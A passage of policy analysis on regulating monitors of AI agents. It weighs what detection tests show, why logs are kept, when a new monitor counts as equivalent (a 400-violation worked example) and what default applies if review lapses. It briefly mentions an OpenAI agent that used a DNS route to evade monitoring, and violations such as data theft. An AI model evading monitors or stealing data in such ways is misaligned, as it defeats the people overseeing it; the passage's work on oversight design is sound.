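The rule can't measure how well a monitor detects violations that the regulator hasn't thought of. Few people, for example, would have thought to test the DNS route that an OpenAI agent used in September. A good score is evidence only about known kinds of misbehaviour. The logs provide some protection against unknown kinds, because investigators can search them once they know what to look for. For that reason, the equivalence clause covers the monitor but not the logs.

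Suppose a developer wants to replace a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning with one that examines its internal activity. The regulator runs both on the same 400 violations. The old monitor catches 360 and the new one catches 370, but the new one misses 25 that the old one caught. If most of those 25 were attempts to steal data, the new monitor shouldn't count as equivalent, despite its higher total. The clause should require the new monitor to do as well as the old one on each serious kind of violation, even though testing this requires planting more violations.

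The rule needs a default in case the regulator misses the review date. If the whole rule expired, developers would benefit from delay, but keeping all of it in force could leave an outdated monitor mandatory for years, as happened with the 90% rule for scrubbers. A better default would keep the logging, coverage and response requirements but let developers use any monitor that passed the latest detection test.
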